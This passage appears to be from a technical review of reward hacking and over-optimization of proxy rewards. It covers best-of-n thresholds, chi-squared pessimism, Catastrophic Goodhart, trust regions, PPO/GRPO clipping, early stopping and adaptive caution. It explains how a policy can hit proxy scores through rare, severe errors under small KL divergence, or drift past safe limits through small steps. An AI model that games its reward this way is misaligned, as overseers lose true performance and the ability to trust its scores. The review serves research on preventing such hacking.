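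The theorem as printed is too general, because it assumes only that the true reward is bounded and never negative. If the top 0.1% of answers in the example are also good, the chance of a good answer from *n* drafts becomes 0.9^*n* − 0.5^*n* + 1 − 0.999^*n*. This rises to 61% at three drafts, falls to 5% at around 45, and climbs back to 63% at 1,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once going up the proxy ranking. A designer who has graded only a few hundred answers may not know whether this condition is met, since few if any of them would be in the top 0.1%.

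When there is a single peak, the HedgeTune algorithm finds it. The designer first collects a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, then converts the proxy scores to percentiles. The algorithm calculates how a slight increase in the setting would change the average true reward, and searches for the setting where the effect is zero. In best-of-*n*, a slight increase in *n* makes answers below the percentile e^(−1/*n*) less likely and answers above it more likely. This dividing line is the 72nd percentile at *n* = 3 and the 99th at *n* = 100. At the hacking threshold, the true reward gained above the line equals the true reward lost below it. For soft best-of-*n*, the equivalent condition is that proxy percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the returned answers. If the true reward has a dip as well as a peak, the effect is also zero at the bottom of the dip, so the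 algorithm could return that setting instead.

HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer, such as a larger reward model. The number of graded answers also limits how high the setting can safely go. Best-of-100 returns an answer from the top 1% 63% of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 graded answers contains only about ten from that group. Calibration happens once, so the setting stays the same even if new kinds of questions from users move the threshold.

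Khalaf and colleagues tested the algorithm in two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They set the true reward equal to this proxy except among the highest-ranked answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the proxy failed on the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-*n* with the best *λ* got about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n*, from about *n* = 50. With 50 drafts, best-of-*n* picks an answer from that top 5% about 92% of the time. The experiment confirms that hedging helps when the proxy fails in a known way, but the researchers chose how it failed.

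The second experiment used failures that arose from training. The researchers took 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each and treated the scores of an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward. They then trained much smaller reward models as proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where hacking appeared, they found a threshold for best-of-*n* and best-of-Poisson, and soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *λ* reached the peak true reward without the later decline. Where a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best choice was *λ* = 0, which gives the model's ordinary behaviour. This is better evidence that thresholds exist in practice, although the "true" reward was still a model's score. The thresholds are averages over prompts, so a setting may be too strong for one question and too weak for another.

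### How many drafts a reward model's error allows

A designer who knows how inaccurate the reward model is can use a theoretical rule to choose *n*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the inaccuracy by *ε*, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward across the language model's ordinary answers. The *coverage* *C* describes how rare the best answers are. If one ordinary answer in a hundred is among the best, *C* is 100.

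Their main bound limits the regret of best-of-*n* relative to the best answers. Without constants and logarithms, the limit is

*C*/*n* + *ε*√*n*.

The first term is the risk of drawing too few drafts to include a good one. The second is the loss from reward-model errors. Best-of-*n* makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most *n*, and the root-mean-square error by at most √*n*. Huang and colleagues also prove that the regret grows this way on some problems.

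The sum is smallest when *n* is proportional to (*C*/*ε*)^(2/3). If the reward model's error is a tenth as large, the best number of drafts is 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times higher, and the regret bound falls by the same factor. *C* is higher when good answers are rarer. A tenfold increase in *C* also makes the best *n* about 4.6 times higher, but it raises the regret bound.

The formula shows how to change *n* when the error changes, but because its constants are missing, it can't determine whether a given application needs 10 drafts or 100. A designer could find a good *n* by calibration, measure the error again later, and rescale *n*. By this bound, an inaccurate measurement would not be disastrous. Underestimating the error tenfold makes the system draw 4.6 times too many drafts and raises the bound by about half, while overestimating it tenfold raises the bound by about 85%. Overestimating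 is worse here because the loss from drawing too few drafts grows quickly, while errors accumulate only with the square root of *n*. For Everitt and colleagues' reward threshold, overconfidence was the worse mistake.

However, the formula requires *ε* and *C* for the specific prompt, and both are usually unknown. A test set gives the reward model's average error, but the model may be accurate on arithmetic and inaccurate on medical advice. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know how many drafts it takes for overoptimization to start, especially for a single prompt.

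### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-*n*, the number of drafts determines both how many options the system considers and how hard it optimizes. Huang and colleagues separate the two with inference-time pessimism. In general, *pessimism* means judging each option by a low estimate of its value, lower where less is known. This method applies pessimism by penalizing the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squared change in each answer's probability relative to the reference distribution. Because the change is squared, multiplying a rare answer's probability by a large factor incurs a very large penalty.

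The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by (score − cutoff)/*β*, or by zero if the score is below the cutoff. The penalty weight *β* is the strength setting. The system carries this out in three steps:

1. It draws *N* answers and scores them.
2. It computes the cutoff at which the multipliers average 1, so that the new probabilities add up correctly.
3. It goes through the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

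If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *β* = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the multiplier rises linearly from 0 at the cutoff to 10 at the top score. Drawing more answers brings the result closer to this target without changing the target, so extra computation does not keep increasing the optimization strength.

The regret bound now contains the terms *βC* and *ε*²/*β*, which balance when *β* = *ε*/√*C*. If the error falls tenfold, the penalty should too, and the bound then falls tenfold instead of 4.6-fold. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. They show that best-of-*n* can match it only under a stricter condition, that no answer is much more common among the best answers than among ordinary ones.

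They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, using Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point.

| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61% | +0.87% |
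| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.10% | +5.61% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.12% | +12.03% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.12% | +12.44% |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism did about as well as not optimizing, and best-of-8,192 did worse. With the two largest reward models, the two methods did about equally well. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best *β* for each case but kept best-of-*n* at 8,192 drafts, and a smaller *n* might have avoided the loss. On two harder sets of questions, the margins of error were four to six points, too wide to show which method was better. Pessimism therefore seems to protect against a bad reward model and give up little performance when the reward model is good, provided that someone can choose *β*.

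*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) evaluates answers by how often they win comparisons instead of by their average reward. Best-of-*n* is still open to reward hacking under this measure. The paper offers a variant that provably removes reward hacking but, according to the paper, may be too conservative in practice.

### Why a KL penalty can fail at every weight

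Huang and colleagues remark that a KL penalty can fall short of their guarantee whatever its weight. To see why, suppose 90% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true value of 0.5, and 10% are good, with a value of 0.6. The reward model scores both kinds correctly, but one answer in 10,000 is worthless and it gives that answer a perfect score of 1.

Ordinary behaviour has an average true value of 0.51, and always giving a good answer would raise the average to 0.6. The best KL penalty weight, about 0.11, raises it only to 0.517. At that weight the system still gives ordinary answers most of the time. If the designer lowers the weight to 0.05 to favour the good answers, the worthless answer makes up 57% of the output. A chi-squared penalty with *β* = 0.01 raises the average to 0.597, and best-of-50 does almost as well.

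The two penalties differ in how they treat a large lead in score. The worthless answer leads the ordinary ones by 0.5, and the good answers lead by 0.1. Under the chi-squared penalty, with the cutoff at 0.5, a lead five times as large gives a multiplier five times as large. Under the KL penalty, multipliers are exponential, so the worthless answer's multiplier, relative to an ordinary answer's, is that of the good answers raised to the fifth power, and any weight low enough to select good answers also selects the worthless one. The KL solution also takes more draws to simulate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.1, accepting and rejecting drafts takes on the order of e^10, or 22,000, draws for the KL solution and on the order of ten for the chi-squared solution.

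*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more extreme result for proxies with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A system can then get an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its true performance stays at the level of ordinary behaviour.

The system does this by behaving normally almost always and very rarely producing something with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*². To raise its average score by 100, the system can produce an error of 10,000 once in 100 answers, at a KL divergence of about 0.13 nats. An error of a million once in 10,000 answers raises the average by the same amount, but the divergence is below 0.002 nats. Whatever the penalty weight, the system can make the penalty negligible by choosing a rarer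 and larger error. If the chance of an error above *t* were e^(−*t*) instead, the divergence would stay near 100 nats however large the error. The chi-squared penalty works better in the heavy-tailed case because the divergence stays at about 5,000 for any *t*, but it too would shrink if the tail were heavy enough.

Light-tailed errors avoid this problem under certain conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. They acknowledge that errors don't seem to be independent in practice. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on the answer's content.

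To see which case applies, they scored 30,000 random strings with each of two reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed, though Starling's for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so the trick would not be worthwhile. These results are reassuring about the two models, but less so about the largest errors, because 30,000 samples contain few of the one-in-10,000 cases that caused the damage in the example above.

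The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow. They are more worried about training that adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence at a target, because the system can then gain by making its hacks more severe and its other answers worse. Capping the reward prevents failures in which the score grows without limit, but not failures like the example with the worthless answer, where no score exceeds 1.

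### Learned temperatures

Several methods published in 2026 use training to set the *sampling temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours words to which it already assigns high probability. The temperature in soft best-of-*n* instead controls how strongly the system favours high proxy scores. The two are related after reinforcement learning, since training makes high-scoring words more likely, but sampling at a low temperature does not use the reward model.

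*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that takes the language model's internal state as input before each word. This network first determines whether to change the temperature and, if so, draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Training rewards both the words and the temperatures according to whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 40.9% accuracy on six sets of maths problems, compared with 39.6% for the best fixed temperature and 39.7% for a schedule that lowers the temperature as the answer proceeds. The largest gain was on a 2024 competition, where the method scored 19.2% and the next best scored 15.0%. The model tried each of the competition's 30 problems eight times, so the lead amounts to ten more correct answers out of 240. Adjusting the temperature more often did not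 always help. On three of the problem sets, the selective version averaged 50.8%, compared with 49.4% for a version that set the temperature once per prompt and 47.9% for one that reset it at every word.

The network learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower temperatures during calculation. The purpose of the higher temperatures is to try more lines of reasoning, which is useful when a mistaken attempt does no harm. This only resembles caution, in that the model commits less firmly where it is less certain.

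*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the temperature only during training and discards the learned temperature rule afterwards, so the rule does not respond to anything in deployment. Each answer would have been most likely at a particular temperature, and the method favours the temperatures matched to successful answers and avoids those matched to failures. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way solved 44.5% of problems on average, compared with 42.6% after training at the best fixed temperature and 42.8% with a rising temperature schedule. The advantage may depend on the setting. When Zhou and colleagues ran the method on their own models, it did slightly worse than the best fixed temperature, at 38.8% against 39.6% for the larger model.

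These results show that a responsive temperature can raise accuracy by a point or two. They provide almost no evidence about proxy error, because a program checks each answer against the known solution, which makes the score very close to the true objective. If the checker had a flaw, the same training would favour the temperatures that most often produced answers exploiting it. Zhou and colleagues recommend the method mainly for domains with automatic checking and urge caution in open-ended or safety-critical ones. To study proxy error, researchers could train the temperature rule on a flawed reward and measure the true objective separately.

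### Setting the strength for each prompt

Some direct evidence supports optimizing more strongly when the proxy is better. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of soft best-of-*n* with a judge of adjustable accuracy. In this model, more drafts always help if the judge is accurate, but if it is inaccurate, there is a best number of drafts, and a best selection temperature for any fixed number. In the paper's approximation, that temperature is proportional to 1 − 2/*n*, a factor of 0.8 for ten drafts and 0.96 for fifty. Once there are a few dozen drafts, the best temperature therefore depends much more on the judge's quality than on the number of drafts.

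They checked the pattern on GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the answers and another language model judging them. When they gave the judge more detailed instructions, the best temperature fell, as the theory predicts, while the best number of drafts hardly changed. They describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative. They also needed the correct answers to find the best temperature.

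The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A verifier scores 75 candidate movements for safety and progress on the task. The researchers added several types of error to the scores and compared four settings of soft best-of-*n* with ordinary best-of-*n*, running 60 cases ten times each. No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error. The researchers describe the benefit of soft selection as modest. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models instead. This reduced reward hacking on maths problems and questions about images while preserving performance, but like HedgeTune it relies on calibration, in this case to set the weight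 of each reward model.

One way to adapt without recalibrating is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty about each draft. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from each draft's score before best-of-*n* selection. With a multiple of 1, a draft that scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1 is adjusted to 0.7, and one that scores 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.4 is adjusted to 0.55, so the system returns the first. The multiple stays constant, but its effect varies by prompt. On a familiar question, all the uncertainties are small and the method behaves like ordinary best-of-*n*, while on an unfamiliar one it is less likely to select unusual answers.

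The method succeeds if the uncertainty estimate is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones that the reward model overrates. It therefore treats an unusual answer as a likely error. This should catch gibberish that scores highly, but it would also penalize a brilliant, unexpected proof. If the reward model consistently overrates flattery, and flattery is common, the uncertainty estimate would be low and the method would choose the flattering answer.

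*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts the selection rule to each prompt. The system draws a set of answers and uses the Hill estimator, a standard measure of a distribution's tail, to examine how the highest proxy scores are distributed. It then chooses a rule somewhere between the exponential multipliers of a KL penalty and the linear ones of a chi-squared penalty. It optimizes strongly if high scores are rare, to find the few outstanding answers, and more cautiously if the tail is heavy. Because the scores have a maximum, a heavy tail here means that many answers score close to it, whereas Kwa and colleagues analyse errors that have no limit. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across several combinations of language model and reward model.

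This setting is responsive and needs no graded answers once it is running. But the Hill estimator measures the tail of the *scores*, not of their *errors*. Two prompts can produce identical sets of scores even if the reward model is right about the top answers to one and badly wrong about the top answers to the other, and the system will optimize equally hard on both. Everitt and colleagues' robot in the shower had the same problem because it could not tell from its reward readings which ones were false. Someone has to grade some of the top answers to tell the two prompts apart. HedgeTune uses such grades, but only once, before deployment.

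## Trust regions and adaptive penalties

Numerical optimization has a much older method for adjusting step size, which checks the result of every step. A *trust region* is the neighbourhood in which an optimizer relies on its current model of a function, and it limits how far the optimizer may move in one step. Its radius is a responsive setting that grows when the model predicts well and shrinks when it predicts badly.

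### The ratio test

Chen (2025), in *Lecture 24*, gives a standard version for minimizing a function:

1. The optimizer builds a simple model of the function from its slope and curvature at the current point.
2. It finds the model's lowest point within the region and notes the predicted reduction.
3. It measures the function at that point and divides the actual reduction by the predicted one.
4. If the ratio is below 1/4, it cuts the radius to a quarter. If the ratio is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, it doubles the radius. Otherwise the radius stays the same. If the function got worse, the optimizer returns to the old point.

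Suppose an engineer is choosing a brush speed *x* for the cleaning robot by weighing the dirt left on a test carpet. The dirt left is *x*⁴ − 4*x* + 3 grams, although she doesn't know this formula. A slow brush leaves dirt behind, a fast one scatters it, and a speed of 1 leaves none. By varying the speed slightly, she can measure the formula's slope and curvature at her current speed.

She starts at speed 0 with a radius of 0.5. The slope there is −4 and the curvature is zero, so the model predicts that a speed of 0.5 will remove 2 grams. It removes 1.94 grams, so she doubles the radius to 1. At 0.5 the slope is −3.5 and the curvature is 3. The model now predicts improvement up to a speed of 1.67, but the region ends at 1.5, so she tries 1.5. She expects to remove another 2 grams, but the carpet ends up 1 gram dirtier than it was at 0.5. She returns to 0.5 and tries a smaller step.

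| Step | Speed | Radius | Predicted reduction | Actual reduction | Ratio | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 g | 1.94 g | 0.97 | Accept, double the radius |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 2.00 g | −1.00 g | −0.50 | Reject, quarter the radius |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 g | 0.75 g | 0.96 | Accept, double the radius |

The model predicted the same reduction in the first two steps, so only weighing the dirt distinguished the good step from the bad one.

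The choice of thresholds matters less than checking each step against the real function. Gould, Orban and colleagues (2004), in *Sensitivity of trust-region algorithms to their parameters*, tested 3,960 combinations of thresholds and growth factors on 24 problems, most with about 1,000 variables. The usual values took 20.6 iterations on average, the best 14.75 and the worst 47. The best combination enlarged the region only when the ratio reached 0.99, but then allowed the next step to be 3.5 times as long. Poor tuning slowed the method, but every run still converged, because the method compares each step with the real function and can undo it.

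### What reinforcement learning borrowed

In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. It has to estimate how well a new policy would do using data from situations the old policy reached. The new policy may lead to different situations, so the estimate gets less reliable the more the two policies differ.

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) bounded this error by proving that the new policy's performance is at least the estimate minus a constant *C* times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. An agent that maximizes this lower bound never gets worse with an update, if it knows the exact value of each action.

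The constant *C* is 4*εγ*/(1 − *γ*)², where *ε* is the largest *advantage* (how much better or worse a single action can be than the policy's average) and *γ* is the weight given to a reward one step later. With *ε* = 1 and *γ* = 0.99, *C* is 39,600. A divergence of 0.01 nats then incurs a penalty of 396, but the estimated improvement can never exceed 100, so an agent that followed the theory would barely change its policy.

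Their practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and limits the *average* KL divergence per update to a fixed number *δ*. This gives up the guarantee of steady improvement, but *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that a suitable *δ* still limits how much one update can reduce performance.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) brought the penalty back in a simpler algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) write in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it is hard to find one penalty weight that works across different problems, or even throughout one problem, because conditions change as the agent learns. One version of PPO therefore adjusts the weight *β* after each update. The weight doubles if the policy's divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it was less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01 nats, a divergence of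 0.03 doubles the weight, 0.012 leaves it unchanged, and 0.005 halves it.

The better-known version uses *clipping* instead. If an action did better than average, the agent gains nothing from raising its probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20%, in one update. The same limit applies to lowering the probability of an action that did worse than average.

Schulman and colleagues compared these limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training without any limit averaged −0.39. The best fixed penalty averaged 0.72, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best clipping 0.82. Each of these limits therefore improved the score by more than 1 point, but adapting the penalty added only 0.02, which is too little to mean much with 21 runs. The adaptive penalty may still save tuning effort, since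 its starting weight hardly matters.

Neither TRPO's limit nor PPO's adaptive penalty includes the ratio test. TRPO's *δ* stays constant, and PPO's rule adjusts *β* according to how far the policy moved, regardless of whether performance improved. If an update moves the policy by exactly the target amount and performance collapses, *β* does not change.

### Relaxing a penalty as estimates improve

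G-learning ties the penalty more closely to how much the agent has learned. Fox, Pakman and Tishby designed it in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) to correct a weakness in Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total future cost of each action in each situation. Each update assumes that the agent will next take the action with the lowest estimated cost. Early on, that estimate is often lowest only because of noise. This is the winner's curse again, and each update can spread the error to other situations.

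G-learning penalizes policies that diverge from a simple random one, and it weakens this penalty as learning proceeds. It therefore calculates early updates as if the agent will choose almost at random, and later ones as if the agent will choose increasingly decisively. The penalty weight after *t* updates is 1/(*kt*), where *k* is a constant. With *k* = 0.0001, the weight is 10 after 1,000 updates, 1 after 10,000 and 0.1 after 100,000. If two actions have estimated costs of 10 and 11, the update gives the lower-cost action a probability of 52%, 73% and over 99.9% at those three points, respectively.

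Fox and colleagues tested G-learning in small grid mazes where a random slide could follow each move. When the costs were also noisy, G-learning made more accurate estimates and learned a better policy than five other methods. One of the five, which always assumed random choices, beat Q-learning at first and then fell behind, a pattern that would make a gradual change worthwhile.

In another test, the agent had to walk past a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 5 for a fall. It sometimes moved at random to explore, so walking along the edge was dangerous. The Q-learning agent walked there anyway. The G-learning agent initially kept further away, because staying safe near the edge requires ruling out one action almost completely, which the penalty discourages.

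This penalty follows a schedule, but Fox and colleagues also tried a version that relaxed it as the agent's average prediction error fell, with similar results. They proved that there is always some weight at which an update adds no bias, but the proof does not provide a way to find it. They chose *k* for each kind of maze from five preliminary runs.

### Adaptive clipping in 2025 and 2026

Language-model training still relies on methods derived from PPO. A common one, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *CE-GPPO* (2025) lists typical clipping limits for these methods. GRPO allows a change of 20% in either direction, while a variant called DAPO allows a decrease of 20% and an increase of 28%.

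Later research has revised the original view of clipping as a trust region. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that clipping cannot strictly keep a policy within the region, because it removes the incentive to move further but does not prevent it. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that clipping has exactly the same effect on training as a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample and jumps at the clipping limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that, as a side effect, the lower clipping limit makes a model's choices more varied and the upper limit makes them less varied.

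Some recent methods adapt these limits. *BAPO* (2025) adapts them when a model trains on answers from its earlier versions. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) replaces clipping but keeps PPO's rule for doubling or halving the penalty's weight, with a target of 0.02 nats and a weight between 0.01 and 5.

The most elaborate controller of this kind is *AGPO* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on GRPO. Before each update, the model writes a trial group of eight answers to each prompt. The controller measures how much their rewards vary, how lopsided those rewards are, and how much the final answers differ. It also measures the randomness of the model's word choices and the KL divergence of the previous update. It uses all five measurements to set a clipping limit between 5% and 40%, and the first three to set the sampling temperature.

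The controller enlarges the permitted update when the model's answers disagree or its word choices are more random, because Hu and colleagues take these as signs that the model needs to explore. It shrinks the permitted update when rewards vary widely or the previous update was large. During training, the limit fell until it reached its 5% minimum.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, adaptive clipping alone raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 65.6% to 66.8%, and on a harder set from 37.3% to 39.2%. Adding the adaptive temperature raised the scores to 67.3% and 40.5%. Removing any one of four signals from the full method lowered these two scores by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and removing reward variation had the largest effect. As with the learned temperatures in the previous section, the gains are small and come from tasks where the reward checks the answer directly. Hu and colleagues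 list reward hacking among the problems they leave open.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures a proxy reward's error as an angle. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, and a policy's score rises as it moves in that direction. The proxy's error is the angle between its direction and that of the true reward. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

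But a policy can't keep moving in a straight line, because an action's frequency can't fall below zero. Once an action's frequency reaches zero, the policy has to turn and move along the boundary of what is possible. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually it may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

The designer gives the stopping rule an upper bound *θ* on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule then tracks how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of change in its frequencies. This rate is highest while the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. Training stops when the next step's rate would fall below sin *θ* times that maximum, so the threshold is 17% of the maximum for a bound of 10°, 50% for 30° and 87% for 60°. Such a step would point so far from the proxy's direction that it would lower at least one possible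 true reward within *θ* of the proxy. If the rate falls steadily during training, the final policy has the highest guaranteed true reward of any policy along the training path.

Karwowski and colleagues examined 30,400 cases in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization got stronger. In further simulations, the peak tended to come earlier when the proxy was less accurate. The correlation was modest (−0.34), but it supports the idea that better knowledge of the objective allows stronger optimization.

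Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in randomly generated environments and over 40% in mazes with a cliff. The losses were high partly because in four cases out of five the true reward would never have fallen, so stopping early could not help. The rule has to stop whenever *any* true reward within the bound might fall, even if most would keep rising.

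If the bound is too large, training stops too soon and loses more reward, but the guarantee holds. If it is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method that produced the proxy, or from expert judgments of the true reward. The calculation also requires the policy's frequencies, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

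In an appendix, they describe a more responsive version. When the rule would stop optimization, the agent instead asks for a proxy with a smaller error bound and continues once the new bound allows it. They prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward if repeated requests shrink the bound towards zero. They did not test it, and few designers have a source of information that reliable. But this version asks for outside information only when the next step depends on it, which could reduce the number of human judgments needed.

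### What the ratio test needs after deployment

The engineer's ratio test worked because she weighed the dirt, which was what she wanted to reduce. Suppose the deployed robot instead measures dirt with its camera and finds that it can sweep crumbs under the rug. Its model predicts that this will remove 2 grams of visible dirt. The camera measures exactly that reduction, so the ratio is 1 and the region doubles, even though the crumbs are scratching the floor under the rug. The test misses this because it only detects errors in the robot's model of the camera score, and the model predicted that score correctly.

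The other methods also do not measure how far the reward or cost they use departs from the true objective. As G-learning collects samples, its estimates approach the average *recorded* cost, so the penalty relaxes on schedule even if the records are wrong. None of AGPO's five signals compares the reward with the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues' rule accounts for proxy error, but only through a bound that someone has to supply.

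A designer could run a ratio test on the strength setting itself if people inspected the results. Suppose the quantilizer's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving from *q* = 0.1 to *q* = 0.05 raises the average proxy score from 0.95 to 0.975, a predicted improvement of 0.025. The owner inspects a sample of afternoons at each setting and divides the improvement she finds by 0.025. If the ratio is close to 1, the robot can continue to a smaller *q*. If it is negative, the robot should go back to 0.1.

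Measuring the ratio takes many inspections. If the quality of an afternoon's cleaning varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, she needs about 2,000 inspections at each setting to get a standard error of 0.25. The predicted improvement from the next halving of *q* is only half as large, so measuring that ratio equally well takes about 8,000. Cautious steps are therefore the hardest to verify, because their effects are so small. A sample of 2,000 also has about an 82% chance of missing a disaster that happens once in 10,000 afternoons.

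The classical method can also undo a bad step completely. When the engineer's second step failed, she turned the brush down and lost only some time on a test carpet. A deployed robot can return to its old setting, but it discovers a harm only by causing it, as happens when *q* is halved after accident-free trials. Preventing the first harm requires another safeguard, such as restricting the system to actions it has already certified as safe.

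### Small steps and total drift

TRPO and PPO measure each update from the previous policy, so the trust region moves with the policy. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. Suppose a policy draws its brush speed from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each update raises the mean by 0.2. Each new policy then has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the previous one, which is the target in *Beyond Importance Sampling*. The divergence from the original policy grows with the square of the number of updates, reaching 2 nats after ten updates and 200 after a hundred.

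Clipping allows similar drift. An action's probability can grow by 20% in each update, rising from 0.1% to 85% after 37 updates, without exceeding the limit. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would never raise that action's probability above 1%, because it always starts from the same reference distribution.

In classical optimization, the method is meant to let the optimizer move far from its starting point, and this does no harm because the optimizer measures an improvement in the true objective at every step. A system that measures only the proxy lacks this protection. It can pass the hacking threshold through a series of small steps that each look successful, because the limit on each step does not depend on how far the system has already moved.

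A penalty tied to a fixed reference distribution limits the total divergence across updates. If the brush policy has to stay within 0.5 nats of the original distribution, it can make five updates of 0.2 and then has to stop. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system that designs power converters, measures the divergence from a frozen copy of the original model and raises the penalty weight exponentially as the divergence exceeds a target. AGPO measures the distance from both the previous policy and a reference. It uses the step from the previous policy to adjust clipping and a constant penalty to hold the model near the reference. When Hu and colleagues removed the step signal, the average divergence from the reference rose by 0.05 nats, compared with 0.80 for the full method.

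An anchor works only while the penalty for diverging from it is strong enough. G-learning penalizes divergence from a fixed random policy, but the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, so it eventually stops constraining the policy. Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can fail severely even if its total divergence is small.

A fixed anchor also keeps the system from using improvements that lie far from its original behaviour, even when the evidence for them is strong. A compromise would be to move the anchor only when someone has checked the current policy against the true objective. Between checks, the system could make any number of small updates, as long as the policy stayed within a fixed distance of the last one that passed.

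## Agents that grow less cautious as they learn

When the anchor moves only after a check, a person decides how cautious the agent should be, but other designs leave that decision to the agent. In some, the agent adjusts a caution setting to fit what it observes. In others, the designer fixes a rule, such as planning for the worst case among all plausible explanations, and the agent becomes less cautious as evidence rules explanations out. The difference matters most when familiar work goes well, because a lower caution setting also applies to actions the agent has never tried. Ruling out an explanation makes the agent less cautious only about actions that looked dangerous under that explanation.

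### A value estimate for every degree of caution

Adjustable settings come mostly from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour without trying anything itself. An action that appears only a few times in the log may look excellent by luck, so the winner's curse is a serious problem. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers each estimate by a penalty that is larger for rarer actions. The designer fixes the scale of the penalty before training, so the agent stays equally pessimistic during deployment even if all the data it receives suggests the penalty is too large.

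*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a room that has four doors, three of them locked. A picture indicates which door is open, but the agent has learned from too few pictures and sometimes misreads one. When that happens, a policy that depends only on what the agent currently sees will try the same locked door forever, and more pessimism would not help. The paper proves that when the logged data is consistent with several possible environments, the policy with the best average result across them generally has to react to what happens during use, and the best policy that doesn't react can do far worse.

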